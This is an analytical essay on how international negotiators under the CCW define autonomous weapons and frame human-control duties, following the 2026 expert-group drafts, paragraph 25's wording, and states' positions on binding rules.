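# Human-control requirements for weapons: regulating the system or regulating the human role

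## The two kinds of rule and where the negotiations stand

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, though official definitions vary in the details. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and states as far apart on the subject as Austria and Russia say that people must keep control of them. They have not settled whether a duty of human control should apply to a class of weapons or to the people who use force. If it applies to a class of weapons, negotiators have to define that class by what the machine can do. If it applies to people, they have to spell out what those people must know, decide and be able to do, whatever weapon they use.

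A loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft carrying a warhead, shows the difference. Soldiers launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there, perhaps for hours, while its software compares the radar signals it receives with descriptions loaded before launch. When a signal matches, the munition dives on the source. The soldiers chose the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar or the exact time of the strike.

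A system-based rule applies to weapons within a defined class, so a lawyer first asks whether the munition has the capabilities that put a weapon in that class. If it does, the obligations might be a ban, a limit on where forces may use it, or a testing requirement. If it doesn't, the rule does not apply, however carelessly the soldiers behaved. Under a role-based rule, the lawyer starts with the commander. The lawyer asks what the commander knew about the radars in that area, including civilian ones, which choices the commander made and which were left to the software at launch, and what limits the commander set on the area and flight time. The lawyer could ask the same questions about an artillery shell.

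The two kinds of rule can judge the same strike differently. If the manufacturer adds a radio link so that the munition dives only after a soldier presses a button, many definitions would no longer place it in the regulated class. But the soldier may have only a few seconds and a poor picture to go on, and a demanding role-based rule would give that button press little weight. Without the link, the munition stays in the regulated class even if a commander sends it for ten minutes over a stretch of open sea where surveillance has found one enemy warship and nothing else. Yet that commander has done nearly everything a role-based rule could reasonably require.

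### From activation to engagement

Activation is the moment a person starts the weapon, and engagement is the application of force to a target. The two happen at almost the same time with a rifle, but may be hours apart with the loitering munition, which has to find objects, identify them and choose one in between. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Specialists call these three steps the critical functions, and most definitions are based on them.

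The gap matters because the commander's information dates from activation. After that, a radar crew can leave or a bus can stop beside the antenna, and the munition will respond only if its sensors detect the change and its designers planned for it.

The designers mostly provided a target profile, which is a stored description, such as a radar signature or a vehicle shape, that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect. Because a profile describes a type of object, it can identify a certain model of radar quite reliably while containing no information about what is next to a particular radar of that model.

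The human role is usually split between a commander and an operator, though in a small unit they may be the same person. The commander decides whether to attack, with which weapon, where and for how long. The operator handles the weapon and may have a screen and a way to abort. Drafters of a role-based rule have to decide which duties each person carries, because the commander sets the limits of the attack but only the operator might see what the weapon is about to hit.

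Armed forces can divide the work between person and machine in several ways. A person may have to approve each attack, or may supervise a weapon that attacks unless the person vetoes it. There may also be neither approval nor veto, as with the munition that has no radio link. If the person does nothing, because of distraction, overload or a jammed signal, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while a weapon under a veto attacks. A crew may also be able to switch one weapon between these modes, which makes it harder to sort weapons into classes.

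### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, already covers all these weapons. Most of the debate is about three of its duties.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. The munition might attack a civilian radar whose signal resembles the stored profile. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm that people should expect is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. This judgement depends on the place and time of the attack, but a commander who launches a searching weapon has to make it in advance for every spot the weapon might strike. Precautions means taking the feasible steps to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing the means and timing with care, and calling the attack off if it turns out to be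 unlawful, which nobody can do if the munition has no link.

These duties bind states and the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use. In that sense, existing law is already largely role-based. Much of the diplomatic dispute is over whether that is enough. Russia holds that it is, and the United States sees no demonstrated need for more law. JURIST reports that most of the governments at the November 2026 conference maintained that the drafters of the existing law did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. States can accept all three duties and still disagree about what they require of a commander who will not know, at launch, exactly what the weapon will hit.

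### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to it, one type of weapon at a time. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), cites the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as its example of a weapon banned before anyone had used it. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and 111 had joined that one by May 2026. Adding protocols by weapon type favors system-based rules, so a duty on commanders that covered all weapons would fit poorly in the convention.

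The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a single party's objection can stop a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by majority. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

The parties first took up the subject in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and at the end of 2016 they created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. The word "experts" is a little misleading, since the group is open to all the parties and its participants speak for their governments.

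In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Elements are building blocks for a text, and the wording left open whether that text would become a treaty. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, used a rolling text, a draft he revised and recirculated as delegations debated it. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to start negotiating on the draft as it stood, and a year later the number had passed 70.

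### The September 2026 report

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari called the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but only a mixed success as a description of the weapons.

In den Bosch presented the contents to a preparatory meeting the following week, and the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* has the full list. The elements characterise the weapons by what a system can do without an operator's intervention, and they affirm that IHL applies. They require control and human judgement, with some detail on how people are to exercise it. They also cover measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, as well as responsibility and accountability. The agreed text therefore already mixes the two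 kinds of rule, since it applies to a class of weapons but most of the duties it sets concern what people do.

The group reached its final text by cutting material. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair's explanation on 3 September for removing one whole paragraph. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. In a working paper summarised by 日本時事新聞, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the group had failed to agree on prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly confirmed general principles of IHL. A ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but was left out of the final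 text. If the ICRC is right, the group mainly dropped the system-based rules, the outright bans on kinds of weapon.

The elements are also not binding. France reminded delegations during the last week that the group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Türkiye went further in a statement on the final day, recorded in the United Nations transcript. It said that it understood the word "must" in the text only to restate obligations each state already has, and that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Other governments clearly read the same sentences as the start of something more. Türkiye and these governments could all join the consensus, which suggests that the wording leaves a lot open.

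### The November 2026 mandate

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, endorsed the September elements and gave the GGE two more years.

The final document, in the version that the UN posted as adopted and 日本時事新聞 summarised, requires the group to produce an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". The word "negotiate" does not appear. The Swiss foreign ministry's release, reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), likewise describes a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument", and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) confirms that the agreement left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's 2028 report must include a recommendation on the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.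 The group will meet for ten days a year. Its 2027 meetings will run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September.

This goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group collected elements for an instrument that it now has to write. It is also much less than most governments had wanted. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked for a short, intensive negotiation of a protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower version, which Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee, offered in a draft mandate of 23 October. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text.

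| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Mandate as adopted | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

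The United States favoured a non-binding text partly because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Treaty supporters tend to give the point about revision too little attention. It is a stronger objection to a system-based rule, because a definition of a weapon class can go out of date, while a duty to exercise judgement probably does not.

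Russia and Austria both endorse human control of weapons but disagree on whether new international rules are needed. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control an important means of complying with IHL but insisted that each state should choose the form of that control for itself. Austria wanted a protocol that draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, and warned that a patchwork of national interpretations would undermine the law.

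Other positions lie between these or are less clear. China supported the continuous development of rules and asked for a mandate acceptable to all. Britain wanted to preserve the September consensus and named no preferred legal form. Japan, in views it sent to the UN in May 2024, favoured effective rules over legally binding provisions. Türkiye said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Even so, the GGE must adopt its 2028 report by consensus too, so any one objector can block a recommendation for a protocol.

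States could write either kind of rule into a binding treaty or into voluntary guidance. Whichever legal form they have in mind, the drafters who meet in March 2027 will therefore face three further questions: whether the obligation applies to the weapon or to the human role, whether it will still work when the technology has changed, and how it would affect weapons that armed forces already own.

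## How a definition of the weapon sets the reach of a rule

A system-based rule applies only to the weapons its definition covers, so delegations that want a strict rule and delegations that want a mild one argue over the same text. In the September 2026 elements, that text is paragraph 25, which the group calls a characterisation but which serves as a definition. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC described the July draft of the paragraph as the foundation for every provision after it and urged states not to reduce its scope.

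The adopted wording describes such a system as a "combination" of at least one weapon with technological components, all "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result. It must also be able to do this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A weapon that fails any of these conditions falls outside the definition, though ordinary IHL still applies to it.

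The wording changed considerably in two years. The table follows the drafting history in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) and adds the adopted text.

| Draft | What the system must be able to do | Change that mattered most for the class |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | Support alone was enough |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage | Support no longer counted |
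| May 2025 | Select and engage | "Select" absorbed "identify" |
| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage | "Identify" returned as a separate function |
| June 2026 | Identify, select and engage | Systems left the class when personnel determined the specific target or group of targets |
| September 2026 (adopted) | Identify, select and engage, with loss of life | "Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated" |

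### The wording of paragraph 25

The word "combination" extends the definition to weapons whose autonomous functions are split between parts. For example, a manufacturer could put the target-recognition software in a ground station and leave the munition with a motor, a warhead and a radio. The two parts together can identify, select and engage a target, but neither can do so alone, so a definition confined to the munition would miss them. Until 2023 the group had referred only to weapon systems, and the reference to components made it explicit that the autonomous functions may be in different places.

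It is harder to say which components belong to a combination. The November 2024 draft required an "integrated combination", and the drafts of December 2025 and June 2026 used the phrase "functionally integrated". Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, reads that older language as including a component only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon under this reading. The newer phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, software elsewhere may process the data, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. The next attack may use different nodes, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

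Sari thinks the phrase "capable of" makes the problem worse. Read literally, it might bring sensors and processors within the characterisation just because they could contribute to such an attack, even if they are not themselves weapons. States might then have to put them through the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which checks whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

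The chair answered on 31 August that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids a term that delegations understood differently. The United Nations transcript of that afternoon gives this some support, since at least some delegations thought they were discussing wording. New Zealand was flexible about the exact words, provided that the components operate together to enable the three functions. South Korea took an American proposal to reword "functionally integrated" as a mere clarification.

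Part of Sari's worry seems overstated. The adopted sentence attributes the capability to the combination, so a radar that could feed data to an autonomous weapon does not itself become one. But the radar might become part of one, which is enough to raise the question about legal review. The chair's explanation helps with interpretation but doesn't restore the lost limit to the text.

"Capable of" also brings weapons with more than one mode into the class. A gun that can fire either on a crew member's approval or by itself is included, even if its crews always use the approval mode. If the definition used "used to" instead, the gun would enter and leave the class whenever the crew changed modes. With "designed to", the manufacturer's intention would be decisive, and a weapon that soldiers had modified in the field might fall outside the class. The previous drafts had "can", so the final week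 changed little on this point.

The group's mandate concerns "lethal" systems. Panama said the word has no legal basis in IHL, which also protects people from injury and civilian objects from damage. The May 2025 draft defined "lethal" as able to kill a person, but the chair dropped that definition in September 2025 as unnecessary. The December draft, the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), was a compromise. It kept "lethal" in the name but did not mention death in the main sentence, and a sub-paragraph kept a system in the class even if forces could use it only to injure people or destroy objects.

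On 31 August 2026, South Korea proposed adding a reference to lethal force to the main sentence. Ireland objected that this would undermine the compromise, and New Zealand said it could narrow the class too far. The adopted sentence mentions loss of life, so South Korea's side seems to have got at least part of what it wanted.

The phrase's practical effect depends on reading it with "capable of". A munition with a warhead that can kill people remains in the class even when it hits an unattended radar. A drone that catches other drones in a net is outside the class. An autonomous weapon that blinds people without killing them also appears to be outside, which is odd in a convention with its own protocol against blinding lasers. A gun that shoots down only unmanned aircraft is a harder case, because its shells could kill a person but nobody is aboard its targets. If the drafters deleted "loss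 of life", the net drone, the blinding weapon and the gun would all be covered.

The last condition, the absence of intervention, is harder to apply than it looks. A supervisor who has a veto but does not use it has not intervened, so the weapon meets the condition. The definition probably excludes a weapon that cannot fire until a soldier presses a button. The phrase "operating the system" also limits whose intervention counts. On a literal reading, an analyst who uploads target profiles at a distant headquarters is not operating the munition.

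The definition's reach also depends on when a person's absence starts to count. A version that the group discussed in September 2025 set that moment with the words "once activated", which the adopted sentence omits. People are always involved at some earlier stage. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, as Sari describes it, political authorities approve the kinds of target, staff develop and check candidates, and a commander approves a prioritised list. A crew then confirms that the object in front of it is the one on the list. A munition that searches for radars takes over only the last few steps. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. If every earlier choice counted as an intervention, no weapon would fit the description in paragraph 25.

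### The dispute over "identify"

The ICRC introduced the idea of critical functions in 2014 to separate the automation that raises legal and ethical concerns from the automation of functions such as navigation and communications. It first listed the critical functions as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A year later it merged most of these into "select", which it defined to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. The GGE's first agreed conclusion, in 2019, listed identification separately and joined the functions with "or".

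The choice between "and" and "or" changes the class more than the choice of verbs does. Let I, S and E stand for the sets of weapons that can identify, select and engage by themselves. A cumulative definition, joined by "and", covers only the weapons in all three sets:

I ∩ S ∩ E ⊆ S ∩ E

Each added function is a further test that a weapon can fail, so the class can only shrink or stay the same. A disjunctive definition, joined by "or", covers the weapons in any of the sets:

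I ∪ S ∪ E ⊇ S ∪ E

If a definition requires only one of several functions, each function added to the list gives a weapon another way to fall under the rule. The November 2024 draft was a hybrid, (I ∪ S) ∩ E, which covered systems that engage a target and also identify it, select it, or both.

A gun system might receive a map on which human analysts have marked enemy vehicles. Its software decides which marked vehicle to attack and when, then fires. The system selects and engages targets, but people have identified them. The November 2024 wording covers this system, but the December 2025 wording does not if "identify" is a separate test. Sari doubts that anyone would sensibly build such a system, and regards it as one that attacks targets people have already chosen. Still, a separate test for identification would give a state one more function it could reserve for a person to keep a weapon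 outside the definition.

A fully disjunctive list, which a system meets by performing any one of the listed functions, would cover too much. It would include a missile that only carries out an attack on a target a person has picked, and perhaps software that only identifies objects. No wording put to the group has counted a system incapable of force as a weapon, but a loose reading of the 2019 list could still be too broad.

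According to the chair's summary of the first 2025 session, which Sari quotes, supporters of "and/or" wanted a broad class without loopholes, while supporters of "and" wanted to avoid regulating or prohibiting weapons that forces already use in accordance with IHL. Supporters of "and" cited the 2019 conclusion as authority, although it actually uses "or". Some governments have used both forms. A group led by the United States used the disjunctive form in a 2022 paper. In 2023, an overlapping group used the cumulative form in the preamble to draft articles and the disjunctive form later in the same document.

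In May 2025 the chair tried to end the argument by deleting "identify", on the reasoning that a system normally has to identify a target before selecting it, so "select" already includes identification. Many delegations liked the shorter wording. Others insisted that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and feared that the change would blur the line between autonomous weapons and weapons outside the group's work.

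The ICRC proposed bringing "identify" back, with a definition that was easy to meet, so the proposal conflicts less with the broad class the ICRC wants than it first appears. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegations discussed this version on the last day of the September 2025 session.

Under the ICRC's definition, a system would identify a target by scanning its surroundings and matching a person or object against a stored profile. Almost any weapon that picks targets from sensor data does that, so adding the verb "identify" would have excluded very few weapons. The December draft kept "identify" without the ICRC's definition.

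That leaves the word open to several readings, of which Sari finds five in the group's records. How many weapons the definition covers depends on which reading a lawyer adopts. If identifying means detecting that something is there, nearly every weapon with a seeker qualifies. If it means matching an object to a profile, the radar-hunting munition qualifies. If it means deciding that an object is a lawful military target, perhaps no weapon does, since a profile match is not a legal judgement. The word can also mean recognising a particular target that a person has already chosen, or building the profile before launch, which people do.

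South Africa proposed on 31 August to require that a system "positively identify" its target, hoping to add certainty and reliability. The requirement would make sense as a duty, but in a cumulative definition, where a weapon must meet every element to be covered, it could exclude weapons too crude to identify anything positively.

Supporters of a disjunctive list also object that if "select" just means giving final approval, a system falls outside the class when a person rubber-stamps its proposals. Sari accepts the concern but not the remedy, and would return to "select and engage", with "select" understood to include identification. The main question would then be which selection tasks people perform before activation and which they hand to the system. This is probably the better reading, but it moves the definition a long way towards describing the human role.

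### Targets that a person has already chosen

The December 2025 draft had a sub-paragraph to stop states from arguing that human programming takes a weapon out of the class. Under it, a system stayed in the class even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. At the March 2026 session some delegations objected that this would cover homing and fire-and-forget missiles. On 5 March the chair added a sentence to narrow the class. In its full form, reached by June, the sentence excluded a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets".

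Whether a missile selects its own target can depend on how the crew uses it. A missile fired at one particular radar may use a seeker to improve its aim, but it does not choose between radars. If the crew widens the search so that the seeker may home in on any radar of that type in the area, the same missile selects its target. Sari notes that such a weapon "shades into" the category that concerns the group.

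The word "group" makes the boundary of the class unclear. Under the June text, a system stayed in the class if a person chose a "set of potential targets" but fell outside it if the person chose a specific group of targets. Four radars that a reconnaissance drone is watching are clearly a specific group, and all radars of a certain model are a set of potential targets. It is less clear which description fits the radars of one enemy battalion when a commander orders an attack on them knowing that they exist but not where they are.

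On 31 August, the chair's only suggestion for the paragraph was to write "specific group of targets", which the United Nations transcript of the morning meeting records as a stylistic change. Bangladesh, Panama, Colombia and the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that the chair's wording could let a system find individual targets within a broader category, whereas the alternative would mean that a person had determined each one. On that reading of the alternative, the battalion's radars would not qualify, and the weapon would stay in the class.

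Ireland raised a different problem, that the exclusion set no limit on how long a system could operate or how far it could travel. An operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable as either increases. The ICRC's working paper, making a separate point about which objects are safe to target, gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. A commander who picked out that bus in the morning would have determined a specific target, so the weapon would be outside the class when it struck in the afternoon. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Panama, Nigeria and New Zealand spoke in favour. New Zealand added that the exclusion should not exempt weapons from safeguards that would otherwise apply.

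It is unconfirmed whether the exclusion survived in the adopted report. It was still in the draft on 31 August, the date that UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, gives for a separate suggestion by the chair on paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair asked delegations on 3 September to leave the paragraph alone because it "might also still change". The main sentence did change between the July draft and adoption. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists several late cuts but does not mention the exclusion. Anyone who wants to rely on it would need to check the sub-paragraphs of the adopted document, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

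With the exclusion, a weapon's status depends partly on what people did before a particular attack, so it can change from one launch to the next. An engineer can test whether a munition can search for targets by itself, and the result will be the same for every launch. But an official deciding whether to license an export could not apply the exclusion by inspecting the munition, because the official would have to know how a future commander will use it.

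Removing the exclusion wouldn't make the definition purely technical either. Lawyers would still have to decide, from the words "without intervention" alone, whether a person who named the target had intervened. So even the part of the elements that most resembles a description of a machine requires a judgement about the human role.

### Broad and narrow definitions

The ICRC (2026) uses one of the broadest definitions, covering any weapon that, after activation, picks and attacks targets by itself when sensor readings fit a generalised target profile. The weapon needs only a simple matching routine, not intelligence, so the definition plainly covers the loitering munition.

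Britain used to define autonomy much more narrowly. In 2018 it told the GGE that a system such as the Phalanx, a ship's close-in defence gun, can detect targets using parameters that its controller has set, but cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. In British military doctrine of the period, "autonomous" applied only to systems able to understand higher-level intent. The munition compares signals with a list, so it would not count as autonomous under that definition.

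China's 2022 working paper to the group is narrower still in its effect. It separated acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones and listed five features of the unacceptable kind:

- enough lethal force to kill
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to stop the weapon after it has started
- indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions or targets
- the ability to learn and expand its functions beyond human expectations

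If a weapon must have all five features to meet the definition, almost none will. A recall command or some ability to discriminate between targets would be enough to exclude a weapon, and one that cannot discriminate is already unlawful. Few armed forces would want a weapon that they could neither stop nor predict, so a ban on such weapons would restrict them very little.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared official definitions in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). They found that states and organisations emphasise different things in their definitions, which leads to different approaches to regulation. They identified four aspects as essential: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use. They wanted a value-neutral definition that describes the weapons without deciding whether they are acceptable.

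China's list does the opposite because it includes indiscriminate killing, which is a reason to ban a weapon rather than a way to recognise one. Paragraph 25 is closer to what Taddeo and Blanchard recommend. Sri Lanka made much the same point on 31 August. It called the paragraph a neutral characterisation that covers systems regardless of what they target, and asked for a separate ban on weapons that target people.

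### Prohibitions before use, and the incentive to narrow the class

The best argument for a system-based rule is that it can apply before anyone fires the weapon. A manufacturer can compare a design with the definition, and a government can refuse to buy or export anything in a prohibited class. A duty on commanders mostly takes effect when somebody plans an attack, and by then the weapons may already be widely stockpiled.

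The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would prohibit developing or using systems that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Designers know what a target profile represents, so the rule can apply while a weapon is being designed. The ICRC doubts that forces could use such weapons in realistic combat without a significant risk of violating IHL, partly because a machine may attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. A rule about each commander's judgement would do little to prevent that.

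The December 2025 draft had a provision of this kind for weapons that cannot comply with IHL. States were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them, except for the minimum number needed for training and countermeasures, which they would later destroy. On 3 September, after the quarrel over "shall" and "should", the chair removed the paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, as Austria noted with regret. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also lost its references to design and development. The group therefore kept a defined class of weapons but gave up some of the rules for which such a class is most useful.

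The main argument against these rules is that governments write the definition with their own arsenals in mind. Campaigners suspect this, and supporters of a cumulative list said openly that they wanted to leave existing weapons unaffected. The December draft also left "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" to be decided later.

There is a case for defining the class narrowly. If it included every homing missile, governments would either reject the rules or weaken them until every homing missile complied. Strict rules are easier to accept when they cover fewer weapons, so a broad class usually gets milder rules. Ireland thought it futile to seek a watertight characterisation before negotiations had begun, and it may be right that delegations cannot settle the definition until they know what obligations will follow from it.

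Even a carefully defined class of weapons leaves out technology that raises similar problems. Yasmin Afina, whose doctoral thesis Sari cites, argues that the focus on lethal autonomous weapons is too narrow because other military uses of AI raise just as many legal questions about targeting. A state that fails to get the definition it wants can also redesign its weapon to fall outside the class, and adding a nominal approval button may be enough.

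## What a rule about the human role requires

An approval button may take a weapon out of a defined class, but the people who first argued for a role-based rule did not count a button press alone as control. The British NGO Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. It started from two claims that it expected most people to accept: a machine that applies force with no human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses a fire button because a computer has signalled, without understanding what is going on, does not really have control. The NGO included the word "meaningful" to exclude the second case and left governments to work out what else the word required.

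Campaigners have kept the phrase "meaningful human control", largely because it links control to blame. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that people can bear meaningful responsibility only for weapons over which they have meaningful control.

Since 2012 the United States has used the word "judgment" rather than "control", calling for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement before launch and then have no further influence over the weapon, which "control" seems to rule out. In its 2019 guiding principles the GGE used neither word, referring instead to "human-machine interaction" at various stages of a weapon's life.

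The December 2025 draft of the rolling text from the GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so that both the use and the effects of the weapons would comply with international law. It joined "judgement" with "control" and used "context-appropriate" instead of "meaningful". "Meaningful" suggests a minimum that every use of force must reach, while "context-appropriate" lets the amount vary. A commander attacking a warship on an empty sea may need to do much less than one attacking a radar beside a market.

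Article 36 (2025) was content with the new phrase and evidently cared less about keeping its own adjective than about keeping the link between legal compliance and human control and judgement. It told delegations that this link was central to the whole rolling text and had to stay.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21, summarises a distinction that Pakistan drew between judgement and control in September 2025. Judgement means deciding whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken the feasible legal precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, halting it, or changing its method or target. It also includes setting the area, the duration and the target's characteristics. On this account, a person can have one without the other. A well-informed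 commander has judgement but little control after launching a munition that nobody can recall, while a poorly informed operator with an abort switch can still halt an attack.

### The wording the group adopted

The September 2026 elements require "control and human judgment". The phrase no longer includes "context-appropriate", and "human" now appears only before "judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the purpose of the requirement is to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict.

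The sentence that went with the phrase changed several times in the last week. Early on, the chair displayed a version that let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. He revised the paragraph after talks on the evening of 2 September and sent it to another informal meeting the next night, so the displayed version shows what was in dispute but isn't a reliable guide to the final wording.

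Some press accounts give the impression that control disappeared from the text. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, has a headline saying that the UN defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them. That is about right, since the group kept the general requirement and cut some of the provisions that gave it content. 한겨레21 compared the June 2026 rolling text with the report posted on 14 September and found these missing, among others:

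- a limit on how many engagements a system may carry out autonomously
- a rule that a system may not materially change its target or mission parameters unless a person makes or authorises the change
- a ban on using a system whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires
- a requirement that the system's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The magazine's report that the clause on parameters was removed is doubtful. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record on the last evening that paragraph 36(d) did not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had already authorised. Türkiye would have had little reason to say this if the clause had already been removed. The day before, the chair had described the changes to what seems to be the same clause as mainly stylistic. Either delegations removed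 it in the final hours, or it survived in a form the magazine did not recognise.

Human Rights Watch thought the report failed to reflect the breadth of the group's progress but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### Why some states resisted "human control"

Delegations spent much of the last week on the change in word order. Israel had objected for some time to treating "human judgement and control" as a single concept. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate on these paragraphs, it argued that joining the two terms encourages readers to infer a duty of ongoing control over the system while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, the mission plan and the decision to activate it, without supervising every stage.

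Britain supported the change for a different reason. Armed forces control their weapons through organisation and technical limits as well as through individuals, and the British delegate called human mechanisms only one part of a broader set of controls. On this view, the judgement that the law requires has to remain human. Singapore and Japan also backed the new order. Greece preferred the old one but accepted the change because it read the text as making clear that people exercise the control.

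Pakistan did not think the text was clear enough. If "human" modifies "judgement" but not "control", a reader may conclude that a machine could control itself. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks for "human" to modify both nouns for a similar reason. Norway already considered "human judgement and control" a major concession and was very sceptical of reversing the order, but it was willing to consider doing so if the rest of the package kept the substance of human control.

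China's position is harder to classify. It sided with Pakistan in wanting human control to be the core of the provision and in asking for the original order. But it also tried to remove or soften most of the specific limits that would have made clear to a commander what control involves.

On the last evening, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. The ICRC also told the group that it did not regard control as a new rule, because IHL already requires those who use weapons to be able to anticipate, direct and limit their effects. On its view, the elements spell out a duty that states already have. Türkiye and the ICRC agree that the text adds nothing to the law but disagree about what the law contains, so Türkiye's statement does little to settle whether that duty exists. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, also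 said that accepting the text did not mean accepting it as settled customary law.

### Who holds the duty, and when

The December 2025 draft placed autonomous weapons under a "responsible chain of command and control", required a human to assess the legal obligations, and called for "those responsible for their use" to be able to anticipate and control the effects. This wording suggests commanders but does not name them. China said that "responsible" was subjective and that no uniform standard for it was possible, though it was prepared to be flexible. Israel wanted to keep the chain of command but drop the legal and ethical assessment attached to it.

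The Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University jointly suggested naming "those who plan or decide upon an attack", the wording of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. This would make clear that a planner who chooses the search area and the target profile has duties, even if that planner never touches the weapon. It would also probably leave out an operator who only launches the munition on orders. The December draft dealt with operators mostly by asking states to give them training, instructions and understandable interfaces. These measures are reasonable, but if only the operator can see what the munition is about to hit, someone also has to give the operator the authority to abort.

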